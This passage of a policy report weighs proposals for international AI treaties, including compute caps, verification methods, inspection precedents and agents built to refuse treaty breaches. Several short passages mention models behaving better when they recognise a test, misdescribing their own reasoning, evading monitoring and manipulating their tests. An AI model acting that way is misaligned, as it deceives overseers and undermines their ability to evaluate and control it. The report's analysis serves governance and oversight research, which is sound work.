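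Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information through verification, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They say the halt could last for decades. They think accepting these drawbacks is better than continuing the race, but their argument is persuasive only if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near as high as they believe.

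They also accept that no government would sign the full text now, and propose a staged approach that begins with confidence-building and transparency measures. The annotated draft, by contrast, advises against smaller steps that allow AI development to continue.

By the proponents' own argument, delay makes limits harder to enforce. The annotated draft assumes that models existing as of August 2025 couldn't do much to advance AI research, so controlling training was enough. That assumption has become less plausible. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. If existing models can do the research, the agency would also have to monitor what people use them for, which is harder and more intrusive.

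### Audits instead of a ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would also have a compute threshold. Developers could exceed the threshold if they accepted audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

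The two plans differ in who bears the burden of proof. The MIRI draft makes a large training run illegal unless the council grants an exception, while the conditional treaty lets it continue until the institutes object. The conditional treaty gives up fewer benefits and could use bodies that already exist, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. But it relies on auditors recognising danger in time, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. National institutes also answer to their governments, which may not want to halt their own leading company.

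### China's new organisation

China has meanwhile promoted a different kind of international AI body. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry did not announce any ratifications or a date for entry into force. Whether the signatures were enough to create the organisation depends on the terms of the agreement, although the ministry calls the signatories founding members and some headlines, such as Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), describe the organisation as already founded.

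The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is meant to have the legal status of an independent intergovernmental organisation, like the IAEA. Its purposes are closer to the promotional half of the IAEA's work. According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), its objectives include wider cooperation, better access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical AI, none of which limits development. The organisation resembles the rival bloc that Villalobos and Maas feared. It could still be useful to supporters of binding limits, because an agency that offers only inspections will have trouble recruiting countries that want a share of AI's benefits.

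### Would the great powers agree?

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that binding agreements between the United States and China "with real teeth" were probably not possible yet. It expected each country to make the most important decisions domestically, for its own security. Supporters of a treaty reply that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis, and that governments will then need a text. This is a good reason to pay a few lawyers to draft one now, but it is not evidence that the political will is coming.

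American critics fear losing the national lead. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns that enforceable limits would help other countries catch up with or overtake the United States. That argument is strong against stopping alone but weaker against a verified limit on both sides, and the United States has less to lose if its lead is only about six months. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade. The MIRI draft doesn't resolve this objection, because existing models stay in use and whoever has the best ones when the treaty starts would keep that advantage.

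Smaller states have reason to fear abuse by powerful ones. Chip registers and lists of researchers would be useful to a repressive government, and only a few countries could carry out a Protective Action. The safeguards are a public statement of reasons, a ban on annexation and a review by the council. The review can come after the strike, and the council can do little to a nuclear power that ignores it. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestrained race is worse, since it could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. That is a fair argument for restraining the race, but it doesn't justify Article XII in particular.

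A commentary from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) calls AI disarmament "a nonstarter" because countries would miss out on cures, inventions and wealth. It points out that software can be copied at no cost, so the United States could share its best models with China. The MIRI draft would reduce the loss by preserving today's models and many specialised uses, but the largest benefits may need the general systems it bans.

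The historical precedents for binding limits on AI are weaker than supporters would like. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Üzümcü used to run the agency that enforces the chemical weapons ban. But Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. States that gave up chemical weapons still had other means of deterrence, including nuclear weapons in some cases, while advanced AI has no obvious substitute.

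Supporters can answer that superintelligence wouldn't be a usable weapon, because it would destroy its owner too, so states would lose nothing by giving it up. This argument works only if leaders believe it, and a government that thinks it can control the technology will see a decisive advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, an idea that many people favoured for nuclear energy in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but would somewhat reduce national sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to say which approach is most feasible.

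### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have just tested their willingness to accept binding limits on weapons that use AI to select and attack targets without a human operator. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The MIRI drafters cite the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a weapon early.

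Support for binding limits seemed broad. In October 2026 a Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Later that month 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Midway through the November conference in Geneva, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

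The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons still couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, attributed the failure to Russian objections, which an all-night session didn't overcome. Experts will instead keep drafting until 2028 and will be responsible for recommending whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

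This suggests that AI limits would be hard to negotiate by consensus among all states. A two-power council like the one in the MIRI paper would avoid that problem but would rely entirely on the United States and China. The majority in Geneva could also write its own treaty elsewhere, as states did with landmines in 1997 after talks under the same convention disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty. Such a treaty can still change how its members behave, but a halt to superintelligence fails if even one capable state stays out.

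## Whether compliance could be verified and enforced

Supporters of broad principles and supporters of binding limits disagree most about whether anyone could catch a cheating state and make it stop. States that adopt only broad principles can leave this question open for a while, because a government that keeps a promise to make AI reliable loses little if its rivals break theirs. A government that accepts a binding limit risks much more, so it will want good evidence that its rivals are complying and a penalty severe enough to deter cheating.

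### One cap, from declaration to penalty

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and one party has a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a realistic rate is about 40% of that. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the site performs:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

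The site could reach the cap in 29 days and pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ in less than three days. Inspectors who visit every few months could miss either run, so the agency needs a continuous record of what the chips are doing.

The state first declares the site, its chips and their planned uses. The agency checks the declaration against electricity records, satellite images and a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner. Inspectors then count the chips and install cameras and seals so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed.

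A month later the agency suspects a breach. The state says its chips spent half the month training a model and the other half answering customers' queries, which would put the training run at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The agency's analysts think the power readings look like a month of uninterrupted training. They ask to re-run a sample of the logged work on a separate machine, and the state refuses because the code is a trade secret.

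Much of this dispute depends on how the treaty is drafted. At 30% utilisation, the same chips would perform only 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations in the month, which would not be a breach even if all of them were for training. The treaty therefore has to specify who estimates the utilisation rate and from what evidence. It also has to define an operation, since many chips run about twice as fast in a less precise number format, and specify whether two shorter runs that produce one model count as one. The refusal is easier to deal with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a treaty can make non-cooperation a violation in itself.

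The head of the agency reports the dispute to the governing body, whose members can accept the state's explanation, demand another inspection or vote that the state is in breach. If they find a breach, they might stop chip sales to the state, suspend its voting rights or refer it to the UN Security Council. If the state is the United States or China, it can veto any sanctions there.

### How ready the methods are

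Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts about how to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They sorted the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle be sufficient without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but technical and security problems remain |
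| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still have to design suitable taps or identify existing ones |
| Sensors around chips | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work accounts for all the computation | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |
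| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others' compliance | Already in use; hard for third parties to check |

The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. They could outline a plausible answer to every problem they found, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a device that has survived attack by experts. "Trusted clusters", small computing sites that both sides consider secure, are also missing. Without one, the state in the example has a fair reason to refuse the re-run.

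Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly judged that the great majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research before anyone can use them. One type of secure processor that attaches to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. Physical inspections could begin immediately, and they argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. They therefore think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. But that depends on letting foreign inspectors into data centres, which governments and companies are likely to resist.

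They would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because these may be hard to detect and one training run can be split across many smaller sites. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement.

Scher and Thiergart's most practical idea may be to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. It could still answer text queries, but it couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code. The owner would give up large-scale training on those chips, so the method suits a ban on large training runs better than a rule that allows some of them.

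### Outside checks on AI companies in 2026

Outsiders have begun to examine AI companies from within. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

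Anthropic had agreed to this assessment. In a treaty dispute, China would have little reason to accept a conclusion if an American company had removed the main evidence for it, and the United States would have as little reason if a Chinese laboratory had done so.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The figures they monitor will include how the company divides its computing power between uses.

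Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check such figures. Each company would log every job its chips run, and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

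Even a 6% error could hide a large amount of computation. The 10,000-chip site performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, and 6% of that is 7.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the cap in the example but more than seven times the MIRI limit. A company with 100,000 chips could hide ten times as much, so a percentage error that is tolerable at a small site could conceal a prohibited run at a large one.

### Whether a cap on compute limits the right thing

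Even a perfectly verified cap on training computation would fail if developers could build dangerous models below it. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its best-known models need less computation than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

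California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks this figure alone would miss some capable models. He said that relying on it had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026.

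David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and could favour richer laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOPs. This could be consistent with Anthropic's figure, which covers most of its models but not necessarily the largest.

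The disclosure is still a serious problem for treaties that monitor only very large clusters. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be enough to train dangerous models. The MIRI draft is less exposed because its limit is 10²⁴, a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. But a limit this low is harder to police, since 100 chips could reach it in less than ten months at the rates used above. Baker and colleagues considered only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their cautious optimism doesn't cover such a low limit.

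Treaty drafters could try to limit something closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, as Radar Digital reported, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability.

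Anthropic would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they help build their successors. Such tests measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, but foreign inspectors would need much deeper access to run them. For a treaty, compute is probably still the best trigger for closer inspection, though it is a poor measure of a model's safety.

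### The record of other treaties

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, have studied how earlier treaties arranged inspections. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states had the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases and used an international body's inspectors in 4.9%. Treaties with more members used international inspectors in 47.4% of cases. International inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

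A deal between the United States and China alone might therefore not need a new agency. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A treaty with many members would probably need an agency, which would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Their analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. Their percentages describe how treaties arranged inspection, not how often inspectors caught violations.

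Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether a state's nuclear programme is peaceful. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each and judged it on technical difficulty, the institutions it needs, political support and how soon it could start. The paper discusses three in detail:

- A public database of news, research papers and shipping records has high feasibility, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent.
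- Voluntary reporting by companies has medium feasibility, since companies already publish some safety information but can stop.
- A complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre has low feasibility, because only a central authority could demand it.

These are one researcher's judgements, but they are awkward for supporters of a compute cap, which needs the hardware inventory before anything else.

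Better information may not be enough either. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* meta-analysis of 53 treaties. The team found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, Poirier told Nautilus. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not.

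Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed like it could make treaties more effective. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with success, which counts against relying on self-reporting, as the Council of Europe convention largely does. Studies also found larger effects around the time of signature than after ratification or entry into force, which gives some support to advocates of broad principles. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. However, larger negotiations tended to produce weaker treaties.

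The meta-analysis is weak evidence about a US–China agreement because it excluded treaties between two countries. States may also accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Given the finding, anyone who proposes an AI treaty without penalties still needs to show why it would work.

### When inspectors find a breach

In 1992 the IAEA's inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them inspect two suspected waste sites, and the Board of Governors found it in breach in April 1993. The Security Council urged North Korea to cooperate but did not impose sanctions. It imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, more than 13 years after the Board's finding, when North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon.

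The chemical weapons treaty had a similar failure in Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of force. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In 2020, investigators from the treaty's agency concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons. Russia had used its Security Council veto to end an earlier joint investigation.

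The chemical weapons treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand such inspections when a great power protects the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. That could help with a middle-sized state, but it wouldn't stop a great power from refusing entry.

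Stronger penalties sometimes work. Years of sanctions helped persuade Iran to accept the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear programme. But the United States left that agreement in 2018, and after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. An attack on a data centre could likewise end the inspections that governments would need to find others.

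Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, assumes the two countries will remain rivals and proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research on its own or getting better at manipulating its tests. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, each side would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Verification could be imperfect as long as it made cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying was the better strategy.

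This standard is more realistic than certainty and less demanding than a permanent cap. But most of Wagman's warning signs are visible only from inside a laboratory, and METR's experience suggests that even a willing company will hold back evidence. Wagman has chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks then become wary of those countries, which puts pressure on their governments without a Security Council vote. A similar list for AI might work against a country that depends on imported chips, but it would put much less pressure on the United States or China.

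### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI might also do some of the enforcing. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents which obey their governments except when an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, the agent would look for provisions that might apply, interpret them, consult any rulings and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk were too high, it would refuse. An agent that scheduled work at the 10,000-chip data centre could decline to start a run that would exceed the cap. States might need fewer intrusive inspections if their agents complied with the treaty automatically.

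AI systems are already fairly good at legal argument. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue a fictional international case. The submissions earned average to superior scores, some of them near-perfect, although the judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation.

A treaty would need stronger evidence of compliance than a model's well-written answers. Small changes in wording can alter those answers, and some models behave better when they recognise a test. A model's explanation may also misdescribe how it reached its conclusion. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law without having followed it. Governments might also suspect that whoever built an agent had biased its reading of the treaty.

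The proposal focuses on agents that states deploy, while companies run most of the large data centres. A government that wanted to cheat could also give the job to a different agent or a person. Each side would therefore need to know which agents the other was using and whether they were still running on the agreed instructions. Checking that would probably again require inspectors in the data centres.
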